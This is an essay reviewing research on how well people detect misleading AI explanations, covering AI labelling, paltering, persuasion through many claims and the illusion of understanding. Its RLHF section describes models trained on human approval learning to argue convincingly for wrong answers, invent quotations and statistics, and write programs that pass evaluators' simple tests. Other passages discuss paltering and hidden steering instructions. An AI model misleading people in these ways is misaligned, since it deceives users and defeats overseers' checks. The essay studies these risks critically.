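Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) take the opposing view, that people are hard to fool. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, they argue that humans have a set of mental abilities for guarding against misinformation. Part of their case is that if listening to others had generally harmed the listener, people would have evolved to stop listening, and communication would not have survived. They compare vigilance to walking down a busy street, where pedestrians seem to ignore each other but are constantly monitoring, and react quickly when someone veers towards them.

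Hugo Mercier, a co-author of the paper, developed the argument in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), which holds that propaganda, advertising and election campaigns usually persuade far fewer people than their reputation suggests. Costello and colleagues cite Mercier's view that people are not gullible when introducing their conspiracy experiments, but their participants moved about as far towards conspiracy theories as away from them.

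The two camps disagree about whether checking is always running in the background or has to be triggered. They disagree less about what makes it work. Neither puts much faith in reading faces, and a defender of vigilance can fairly object that lie-detection experiments remove most of what people normally use, by having them judge strangers they know nothing about. Four kinds of information about a speaker matter most:

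- the speaker's track record, meaning how often they have been right before
- their interests, and whether they gain if the listener believes them
- their reputation among other people who have dealt with them
- what a lie would cost them if someone found out

If vigilance depends on these cues, people could be poorly defended against a speaker for whom the cues are absent or wrong, even if they are well defended against each other.

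### The cues when the speaker is an AI

Regular users have plenty of evidence about a chatbot's **track record**, much of it favourable, but it can easily mislead them. Past honesty is a less reliable guide to a chatbot's future behaviour than to a friend's, because a chatbot's behaviour depends partly on instructions from the company deploying it. Users usually can't see these instructions, and the company can change them overnight while keeping the same name and logo. GPT-4o promoted or refuted conspiracy theories depending on the instructions Costello and colleagues gave it. Users also base their impression on answers they can check, such as whether a piece of code runs, which are weak evidence that the chatbot can be trusted about a pension or a political claim.

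**Interests** are even harder to judge. A language model earns no commission, so it can look neutral, but the company that runs it may well have a stake in the answer. To notice this conflict of interest, the user has to think about the company rather than the software. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) argue in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that people differ widely in whose interests they think a chatbot serves. One user may treat an answer as expert opinion while another treats it as scripted corporate messaging.

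The examples come from transcripts of an earlier experiment in which a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Some who resisted accused the chatbot of being naive. One complained that it saw everything "as sunshine and rainbows", and another that it accepted whatever anyone wrote down as the truth. These users were suspicious of the chatbot's judgement rather than its aims, and their suspicion protected their belief in a conspiracy theory from its counterarguments.

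A human liar's **reputation** suffers when people compare what they were told. Neighbours may discover, for example, that a builder told each of them a different story. Conversations with a chatbot are usually private, so a model can give people different accounts of the same matter without any of them knowing. Reputation still offers some guidance, because journalists and researchers test the main systems and publish what they find, but their test conditions may differ from those of the user's conversation.

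The penalties for lying largely disappear when an explanation comes from a language model. A person who insists on something and turns out to be wrong loses face, and perhaps a job, so their refusal to back down is some evidence that they know what they are talking about. A language model risks neither. MIT Sloan describes a study in which staff at Boston Consulting Group questioned a model's suggestions for a business case. The harder they pushed, the harder the model defended its original answer. Someone who interprets that persistence as they would a colleague's will become more confident for no good reason. The company behind a model can lose customers or face a lawsuit, which gives it a reason to prevent blatant falsehoods, but much less reason to prevent selective emphasis, which is harder to prove.

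A written explanation has no face or voice to judge, but readers may lose little by that. Bond and DePaulo found that people correctly judged whether a statement was a lie or the truth only 54% of the time, which suggests that such cues don't help much. The content survives best in writing. A user with relevant knowledge can still notice that an explanation contradicts itself or conflicts with what they know.

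### Labelling text as AI-written

One remedy is to tell readers that an AI wrote the text. The European Union's AI Act requires labels on some AI-generated material, and supporters hope the labels will make readers think more critically.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI label makes a message less persuasive. Each of 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no author. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The AI label did not significantly change support (an estimated effect of 0.11 points compared with no label, and −1.04 compared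 with the human label) or how accurate people thought the message was.

People also noticed and believed the label, since 94.6% of those told that an AI was the author accepted it. The experiment can't rule out a modest effect. Its 95% confidence intervals include the possibility that the AI label reduced support by up to 1.7 points compared with no label, or 2.9 points compared with the human label, which are about 18% and 30% of the messages' average effect. Older participants did respond somewhat less to messages with the AI label than to those with the human label.

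Two features of the design made a null result more likely. Both labels claimed expertise, so they differed less than "chatbot" and "professor" would have. The researchers also asked for messages built on evidence and expert endorsement, a style that may persuade people whoever the author is. They corrected any factual errors, so the study included no misleading messages and can't show whether a label helps people resist them.

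*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, collects earlier studies, which had mixed results. In one, people judged arguments less persuasive when the researchers attributed them to an AI instead of a human. In another, participants considered the source less competent once they knew it was an AI, but rated the advice just as highly and were just as willing to use it. The results probably differ partly because some studies ask people how persuasive a message is while others measure whether it persuades them, and readers who think less of AI writing may still be persuaded by it.

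### When people take the AI for a human

*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference in persuasion between people who were told they were talking to an AI and people who were told they were talking to an "expert". The study used conversations, in which the speaker's identity might matter more than in a one-off message. GPT-4o argued with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another unsupported belief that they held. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and other beliefs by about 5.

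Some participants in the expert group doubted that their partner was human. In their comments afterwards, 45% clearly referred to a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result. Boissin and colleagues conclude that the facts and evidence persuaded participants. In an interview for *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025), however, Boissin cautioned that the source could still matter in other settings.

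In at least two experiments, who people thought they were talking to affected how much they changed their beliefs. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind*, in Tech Policy Press, reports that people changed their beliefs more when they thought the messages came from a human expert, but not when they thought the messages came from ChatGPT. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) expected the AI label to reduce belief more than a human label, but found the reverse. Their 554 participants had negative views of COVID-19 vaccines and debated a conspiracy theory with Claude Sonnet 4. Some knew it was an AI. The researchers told others that it was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, and made this believable with delays, spelling mistakes and office hours. Belief fell by 7 points with the AI label and by about 13 with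 the human one.

The size of that gap is uncertain because Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, roughly a third of that group. Those who remained may have been more trusting in general. If the 87 had moved only as far as people in the AI group, including them would shrink the gap from about 6 points to 4. If they had not moved at all, the gap would be less than 2 points.

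The participants also rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI and as less of a threat to their freedom to make up their own minds, contrary to the assumption that people see machines as impartial. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have grown warier of chatbots, particularly on health. If they are right, an AI label may now discourage belief more than it did in Gallegos and colleagues' 2024 experiment. Even so, the people who knew they were debating an AI moved 7 points after only three rounds of conversation.

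### Arguing less with an AI

Knowing that a speaker is an AI could also make people easier to persuade. In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) describes experiments, run with a colleague, in which a language model argued against each participant's position on a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to another person.

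People who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed openly less often, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own view. They were also more persuaded. Tomaino suggests they argued less because people enjoy changing someone's mind and don't expect to change a machine's. In pilot studies, many described an AI's position as fixed or thought an AI couldn't really hold an opinion. Arguing back also reinforces a person's own view. For example, someone who replies that mornings are better for motivation has given themselves another reason to prefer mornings, and they lose that reinforcement if they don't reply.

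Three variations support this account. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, or gave them the goal of persuading it. The advantage disappeared when participants received a one-way message. Tomaino reports the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is hard to know how much arguing back protects people. The last result is consistent with the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, who used one-way messages and found no advantage for either author.

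Reason reports a similar pattern from a study of online debates with GPT-4, in which people who believed their opponent was an AI moved further towards its position. That evidence is weaker because those beliefs were not randomly assigned. People who found an argument unusually good may have been more likely to think it came from an AI.

The debunking experiments do not show the same reluctance. Boissin and colleagues found that people used a slightly narrower vocabulary with the AI, but found no significant difference in the words that connect an argument. In the study by Ballot and colleagues, participants reported slightly more counterarguing against the AI, but the difference could be due to chance. The measures differ, since Tomaino looked at what people wrote, while Ballot and colleagues asked whether people had thought of objections, which they might have kept to themselves. The topics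 differ too. Someone with a casual preference for morning exercise may argue mainly for fun, but someone who believes that a government is hiding vaccine deaths has other reasons to argue. The reluctance to argue is therefore most likely to matter in everyday advice about what to buy, eat or watch, where people have opinions but little urge to defend them.

### Knowing that it is an AI, and knowing that it is steering

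All of these experiments varied whether people thought they were dealing with a machine, but none told people what the machine was trying to do. An honest chatbot and one with a hidden goal would carry the same label, so the label can't help a reader tell them apart. At most it makes the reader more suspicious of both. Labeling AI text could help readers spot manipulation only where AI and human messages are mixed and one kind is more often manipulative.

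People respond more to a different kind of cue, information about a speaker's leanings. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. They all knew it was an AI. Before the conversation, some participants read that its training data favoured sources aligned with the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message added a photograph of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a politician from that party.

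Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, with the strongest warning. Among people who had firmly held the misconception, the share who completely reversed their view dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%. Warned participants also wrote and argued more, which fits Tomaino's idea that people resist partly by arguing back. A warning about manipulative tactics might work similarly, as might a "Sponsored" label, which also points to the source's interest.

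But people resisted ChatGPT indiscriminately. The researchers had told it to be truthful and to argue for the consensus among economists, so the people who resisted it more ended up with less accurate beliefs. Democrats and Republicans read opposite warnings about the same model, and the warnings made it less persuasive to both. ChatGPT was also steering people in every group, because its instructions fixed the conclusion before the conversation began. The warnings were about its politics and did not mention those instructions.

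## Judging the facts and the reasoning

A reader who is unsure about a source can still check whether the explanation's statements are true and whether they support its conclusion. Around 1980, the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model, which describes when people do this. "Elaboration" is their term for thinking about the arguments in a message. On their account, people weigh arguments when the issue matters to them and they have the time and knowledge to do so. Otherwise they go by surface cues, such as how expert the speaker sounds or how many arguments there are.

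### Strong and weak arguments

In the classic test, *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981), Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman played students a recording of a proposal to make everyone pass an exam in their main subject before graduating. Some students heard strong arguments, such as figures showing that standards had risen where universities had introduced the exam. Others heard weak arguments that relied on opinion and anecdote. The researchers also varied the proposal's supposed source (a commission led by a Princeton professor, or a class at a local high school) and when the exam would start (the next year, or in ten years).

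Students who might have to take the exam were strongly influenced by the quality of the arguments and only slightly by their source, while the source mattered more than the arguments for students who would have left long before the exam started.

Caring about a question and taking time over it do not necessarily protect people from bad explanations. Petty and Cacioppo sorted arguments into strong and weak by asking people to think about them and seeing whether their thoughts were mostly favourable. "Strong" therefore means convincing on reflection, and a strong argument can still be unsound. A deceptive explanation that still seems right after a few minutes' thought would count as strong in this kind of experiment, and it would persuade careful readers in particular.

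*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people evaluating answers from language models also relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. These surface cues are poor guides, because a model can produce a long, formal answer full of citations for almost any conclusion.

### A false conclusion from true statements

Danry and colleagues imagine someone who reads that "vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis" and asks an AI assistant whether this is right. The assistant replies that vaccine production adds to greenhouse gas emissions through lyophilization (freeze-drying) and chromatography (a way of separating substances), which it says give off carbon monoxide. Manufacturers use both processes, but there is no evidence that either causes significant greenhouse gas emissions.

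Danry and colleagues do not confirm the claim about carbon monoxide, and a fact-checker might well object to it. A more careful explanation could omit the claim and support the same conclusion using only true statements.

| Statement | Can a reader look it up? |
|---|---|
| Manufacturers freeze-dry some vaccines | Yes, and it is true |
| Manufacturers use chromatography to purify some vaccines | Yes, and it is true |
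| Both processes use electricity | Yes, and it is true |
| Much of the world's electricity comes from burning fossil fuels | Yes, and it is true |
| Burning fossil fuels releases carbon dioxide, which warms the climate | Yes, and it is true |
| Vaccine production emits more than any other activity | The explanation leaves this out, and it is false |

The five true statements show only that making vaccines adds something to global warming. The reader has to compare quantities to get from there to "leading cause". For the claim to be true, vaccine factories would have to emit more than all the cars, lorries and buses on earth, which produce roughly a tenth of the world's greenhouse gas emissions.

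A reader can find the gap in the reasoning without figures by replacing vaccines with instant coffee. Manufacturers also freeze-dry some instant coffee, using electricity that often comes from fossil fuels. The same reasoning would make instant coffee the leading cause of the climate crisis, but vaccines and instant coffee can't both be the leading cause.

Looking up each statement separately would not reveal any of this. A reader could probably confirm on a medical website that manufacturers freeze-dry vaccines, but the site is unlikely to rank the world's sources of greenhouse gas. Checking might even mislead the reader further, since someone who confirms all five statements has some reason to trust the explanation more.

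Going from "some" to "most" resembles a hasty generalization, which draws a broad conclusion from too little evidence. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people who rated the logic of arguments gave hasty generalizations higher marks than slippery-slope arguments or appeals to what the majority thinks. They were about equally confident in their ratings whether or not an argument contained a fallacy. So people may miss this kind of error and have little sense that they might have missed something.

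### Paltering and omission

The vaccine explanation is a palter, meaning that it is true but misleading. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers et al., 2017) distinguishes paltering from lying by omission, which is keeping quiet about something relevant. In its example, a company's sales have grown for ten years, but the company expects no growth next year. A manager who is asked about next year and replies that sales have grown consistently for a decade has paltered. If the manager never raises the subject, that is only an omission.

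Rogers and colleagues found that negotiators often palter, which means misleading someone with true statements, and that many prefer it to outright lying. People who palter tend to excuse themselves because what they said was true, while the people they mislead care about the false impression. Similarly, a language model can follow an instruction to be truthful and still mislead people if the instruction covers only individual statements.

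Fact-checking usually has the same loophole. To measure accuracy in their first three conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues had an automated fact-checker rate 95,705 claims from 0 to 100. This is a sensible way to find invented evidence, but the vaccine explanation would score close to 100.

To catch an omission, the reader has to ask what else must be true for the conclusion to follow. General knowledge is enough to do this in the vaccine case. It is much harder to notice that an explanation of a drug's benefits leaves out the one trial that found no benefit, because nothing in the text points to it.

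### Convincing and wrong

Early experiments with language models tested how well people catch errors when they are trying to. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true or false, with no time limit. The claims came from a game in which players write statements to fool each other, and checking each claim required at least two sentences of evidence. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, judged 78% of them correctly. The table shows people's accuracy on the claims ChatGPT judged correctly and on those it got wrong.

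| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| The passages and the explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation were less accurate than people who read nothing. Adding the Wikipedia passages did not significantly help, although people took the time to read them. Arguments for both sides prevented much of this drop in accuracy but also made people less accurate when ChatGPT was right.

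Across all the claims, people were about as accurate with explanations (74%) as with passages (73%), and took less than half the time. On the figures in the table, reading explanations leads to higher accuracy than reading passages only if the AI is right more than about 70% of the time, though the exact threshold is uncertain because each group had only 16 people. Newer models are right more often than that on many kinds of question, so their users may be better informed on average but still find it hard to notice the remaining errors.

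When people correctly rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason (41% of cases) was that it contradicted itself. One claim was that Charles Evans Hughes, an American judge, died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called this false, but then said that Hughes died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and is buried in the Bronx. People can notice this contradiction without knowing anything about Hughes, but they can't use this method to catch a wrong explanation that is consistent.

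### Training on human approval

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers train the first model to produce answers that score well. If the raters can't tell a correct answer from one that only looks correct, this training rewards both.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model with human feedback makes its errors harder to catch. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Their pay doubled if they chose correctly. In the other task, ten students with programming experience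 had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it.

The researchers ran two versions of the reading task, training the model on ratings of similar arguments in one and on the public's ratings of chatbots in general in the other. In all three set-ups, evaluators approved the trained model's output 6 to 14 percentage points more often, while its correctness barely changed.

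| | Evaluators' errors, before and after training | Wrong outputs approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

On the reading questions, evaluators who faced the first trained model were wrong more often than the 50% expected from random guessing.

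Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to dismiss. Some defended one answer at first and the other by the end. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their mistakes in reasoning were subtler. The model also picked out fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, or invented quotations and statistics. One evaluator approved a wrong answer because of invented statistics. The model's wrong programs had usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training they began to pass all of the few simple tests that evaluators wrote.

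Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the training. In the reading task, the software had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that predicted ratings saw no passage at all, so the language model could learn only how to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues restored the passages in one set-up, and also switched to a newer model that reasoned step by step, training raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%.

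This is a strong objection to the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. It weakens the findings about the evaluators less, since Chandna and colleagues did not repeat those tests. The evaluators had the full question, a financial reason to be careful and some time to check, but arguments that a model had learned to make convincing still misled them. However, the time limit was tight, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which most people would need about 15 minutes to read.

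### A later test with a reasoning model

The models in both these studies are now old. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used DeepSeek R1, a 2025 model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. They took problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam and gave them to 125 people with a high-school education, most of whom could not have solved them. Each person judged eight of the model's answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

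The table gives the share of answers people accepted, calculated from the researchers' accuracy figures. Here d' measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 0.19 |
| An explanation arguing for it | 75% | 58% | 0.46 |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 0.58 |
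| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 0.32 |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 0.54 |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't quite support their conclusion that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that the other explanations were persuasive without being informative. People who saw the full reasoning were just as accurate overall (60.4%) as those who saw the arguments for and against. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which the researchers call false trust, was highest among people who saw no explanation.

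One-sided explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, but the increase was larger for right answers. Each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements, so many of the differences between groups could be due to chance. The clearer finding is that every group accepted around half of the wrong answers. These people had a motive to think carefully and plenty of material to think about, but they lacked the knowledge to judge it, which the elaboration likelihood model treats as just as necessary as motive.

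### More claims, more persuasion

A conversation with a chatbot also contains far more statements than a single explanation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied about 91,000 conversations in which 19 models tried to change people's political opinions. They compared eight strategies, including telling stories and appealing to moral values, and found that giving the user lots of facts and evidence was the most effective. This strategy moved opinion by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across strategies, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

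The extra claims were less reliable. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the average conversation contained 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% (between six and seven) were inaccurate. Across all conditions, the average was 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% (about one) were inaccurate.

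The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. Telling one model to use fabricated information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. The inaccuracy seems more like a by-product of making so many claims.

A later paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. These included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had paid time to research them. The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, Claude raised about three times as much extra money for charity as professional fundraisers did.

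The debaters took a minute and a half to write each reply, which averaged about 54 words. The AI systems averaged 294 words and replied almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and its advantage over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. Because the messages were also shorter and slower, this result can't be attributed to the number of claims alone. But the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

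More claims might persuade people for several reasons. Each claim could add a little, or a longer list could be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds compelling. People might also take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Petty and Cacioppo demonstrated this last effect in 1984 by giving students either three or nine arguments. Students with no personal stake agreed more after nine, even if the arguments were weak. Extra arguments persuaded students with a stake only when the arguments were strong.

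People in the 2026 experiments showed little sign of telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners thought the speaker had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. These results could equally come from people who don't weigh arguments or from people who weigh them but have no way to tell which are true.

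The elaboration likelihood model also predicts that opinions formed without much thought will fade sooner, so if the AI had simply overwhelmed people, its effect should have worn off faster than that of the human persuaders. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI kept at least as large a share of its effect, although both later figures are small and imprecise.

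### How long checking would take

People in the experiment by Si and colleagues took an average of 2.53 minutes to check a claim against Wikipedia passages. Multiplying that time by the number of claims in the conversations from the persuasion experiments gives a rough estimate of how long it would take to check them all.

| Conversation | Claims | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| Average political conversation, 2025 | 5.6 | 14 minutes |
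| Most persuasive settings, 2025 | 22.1 | 56 minutes |
| AI slowed to human speed, 2026 | 12 | 30 minutes |
| AI at full speed, 2026 | 37 | 1 hour 34 minutes |
| Conspiracy theory conversations, 2026 | 40 | 1 hour 41 minutes |

The conversations about conspiracy theories usually took five to ten minutes, and those in the 2026 political experiments took about 14, so checking a full-speed conversation would take six to seven times as long as having it.

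The estimate could be too high, because Si and colleagues chose claims that were hard to verify, and many claims in ordinary conversation are simpler. It could also be too low, because they supplied the relevant passages, which a reader at home would have to find. The checking would also be unreliable. People given the passages judged 27% of the claims wrongly, and at that rate a reader who spent an hour and a half on 37 claims would get about ten wrong.

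Hardly anyone would do this for a casual question, though people can save time by, for example, checking only the claims that the conclusion depends on. Checking facts can also fail to reveal what is wrong with an explanation. The five statements in the vaccine explanation would take about 13 minutes to check, and all five would turn out to be true.

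## The feeling of having understood

Few readers will spend an hour and a half checking a chatbot's claims. Most stop once they feel they have understood the explanation. That feeling is unreliable, particularly when the subject is how something works.

### Rating, explaining and rating again

In 2002, the Yale psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, before and after explaining how some of them work. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the same effect, describes the procedure. Participants learned to use a 1-to-7 scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated their understanding of 48 items, such as can openers and zips. They explained in writing how four of the items work, showing how each step causes the next, and rated their understanding again. Finally, they answered a question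 that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and gave another rating.

People's ratings of their own understanding fell by roughly a point after they tried to write the explanations, although nobody had marked their work or told them anything new. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. The basic effect is secure, and Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024) replicated it in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, across three preregistered studies with 607 people in total.

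Some of the drop occurs because people tend to give higher ratings the first time they answer a question than the second. Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, also mentions regression to the mean, the tendency for extreme first answers to be followed by answers closer to the average. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) included control groups that explained nothing. Wilson points out that ratings fell in those groups too, but by less. Explaining therefore does lower people's opinion of their own understanding, but a simple before-and-after comparison exaggerates the effect.

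Meyers and colleagues also found that the drop spreads to other topics. People who tried to explain how a zip works then reported knowing less about how snow forms. In Wilson's experiments, ratings fell even more for devices that people had not explained than for those they had, and part of the drop remained a week later. So a failed explanation seems to make people humbler in general, without necessarily showing them which piece of knowledge they lack.

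### Why mechanisms mislead people most

Rozenblit and Keil found a much smaller drop, or none, for facts such as the names of capital cities, for procedures such as cooking pasta, and for the plots of films. General overconfidence would have inflated all of these. (One later result disagrees in part: *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a University of Waterloo thesis, found the illusion for film plots as well, but not for common procedures.)

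People overestimate their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts or procedures, probably because they can't check it as quickly. Someone who wonders whether they know the capital of Peru either comes up with Lima or doesn't. With a procedure, they can remember having done it. A mechanism is harder to check because it has parts within parts and no obvious point at which an explanation is complete. People also rarely have to explain mechanisms aloud, so they seldom find out that they can't.

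People feel they understand a zip because they know what it does, can see its teeth and slider, and use it every day. They mistake this sense of the whole for knowledge of how the parts interact. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that they answer an easier question than the one they were asked. A person who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker wants to know which button to press, not how short-range radio works, but people use the same words for both questions.

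People also count other people's knowledge as their own. Wilson describes an experiment by Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb in which participants read about made-up phenomena. Participants rated their own understanding higher when the text said that scientists understood the phenomenon and that the explanation was easily accessible. Since the phenomena were invented, the higher ratings can only have come from the belief that someone else understood them. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* extends this to search engines and AI systems, arguing that people may feel they know whatever they could easily look up, and that this feeling will grow as looking things up gets easier.

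### Less sure of the policy, just as sure of the opinion

If people hold strong opinions because they overrate their understanding, then showing them how much they overrate it should make their opinions more moderate. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, tested this with 198 Americans and six policies, including a national flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. Each participant explained how two of the policies would work. Average self-rated understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. Among participants who gave their positions both before and after explaining, the average distance from neutral fell from 1.41 to 1.28 on a scale from 0 to 3.

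In a second experiment, some people explained how a policy would work, and others listed their reasons for supporting or opposing it. Listing reasons lowered people's self-rated understanding only slightly and, on average, didn't moderate their positions. Fernbach and colleagues argue that reasons can draw on values, hearsay and general principles, none of which require much knowledge of the policy.

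The original moderation was small, and later attempts to replicate it failed. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio tried three times, with between 306 and 405 participants each time. Explaining policies still lowered people's ratings of their own understanding, but it did not significantly change how extreme their positions were. FORRT's *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, an entry in an online database of replications, lists another failed attempt from 2023, in which people took more extreme positions after putting their understanding into words.

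The failures matter because a reader might notice that they never quite followed a misleading explanation and still believe it. The participants noticed gaps in their understanding but kept their opinions. An opinion about a tax may rest on party loyalty or a sense of fairness, in which case losing confidence in the details wouldn't weaken it. A belief someone got from a chatbot ten minutes ago might be easier to change, but these experiments don't test that.

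### Reasons that satisfy without explaining

The feeling of understanding can also come from text that explains nothing. In 1978, the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues had someone ask to go ahead of people who were about to use a photocopier. The request came with no reason, a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour was small if the asker had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if they had more.

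| Share who let the person go first | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The second row shows that the empty reason stopped working once the request inconvenienced people. Popular accounts usually report only the first row and conclude that the word "because" is enough to make people agree. The first row is also weak evidence, since each percentage comes from about 15 people and the gap between no reason and an empty one amounts to five people. In a partial replication in 1985, Valerie Folkes found people less willing to give way to someone who just didn't want to wait, which means they were paying attention to the reason. The safest reading is that people accept an empty reason when little is at stake.

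In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues tried empty explanations in a prototype app that recommended meals, and people trusted it about as much as they did with real explanations. The study had only 30 participants, so it could easily have missed a difference. But Kim, Vaughan and colleagues also note in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that the mere presence of an explanation can make people trust and rely on an AI system, whether or not the system deserves it.

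Irrelevant detail can be more convincing than an empty phrase. Deena Weisberg and colleagues (2008) gave people short descriptions of psychological findings, each with a good or a bad explanation. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The bad explanation was that people make more mistakes when they have to judge what others know, which only restates the finding. Some versions included a claim that brain scans pointed to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge, which doesn't explain the finding either.

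People without training in neuroscience could tell good explanations from bad ones. However, adding a sentence of irrelevant neuroscience made the bad explanations considerably more satisfying to them, while the good ones gained little. Students who had taken a neuroscience course were also swayed. Experts were not, and they found good explanations less satisfying with the irrelevant neuroscience added. Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues replicated the effect in 2015 and found that adding pictures of brains made no further difference.

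The experts' knowledge protected them, but Danry and colleagues found in their headline study that thinking of oneself as knowledgeable helps much less. Language models can also produce technical detail easily. Mentioning freeze-drying and chromatography made the vaccine explanation more convincing, much as mentioning the frontal lobes did.

### What AI explanations do to confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how the length of an AI's explanation affects people's confidence in its answer. Their 301 participants read three language models' answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Most participants knew little about the topics, so they had to rely on the explanation. The researchers chose questions of varied difficulty, and the models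 got between 50% and 63% of them right.

The researchers measured how well confidence tracked correctness by calculating the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Under signal detection theory's bell-curve assumptions, these scores correspond to a d' of about 0.3 for the people and about 1 for the models. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed little of it.

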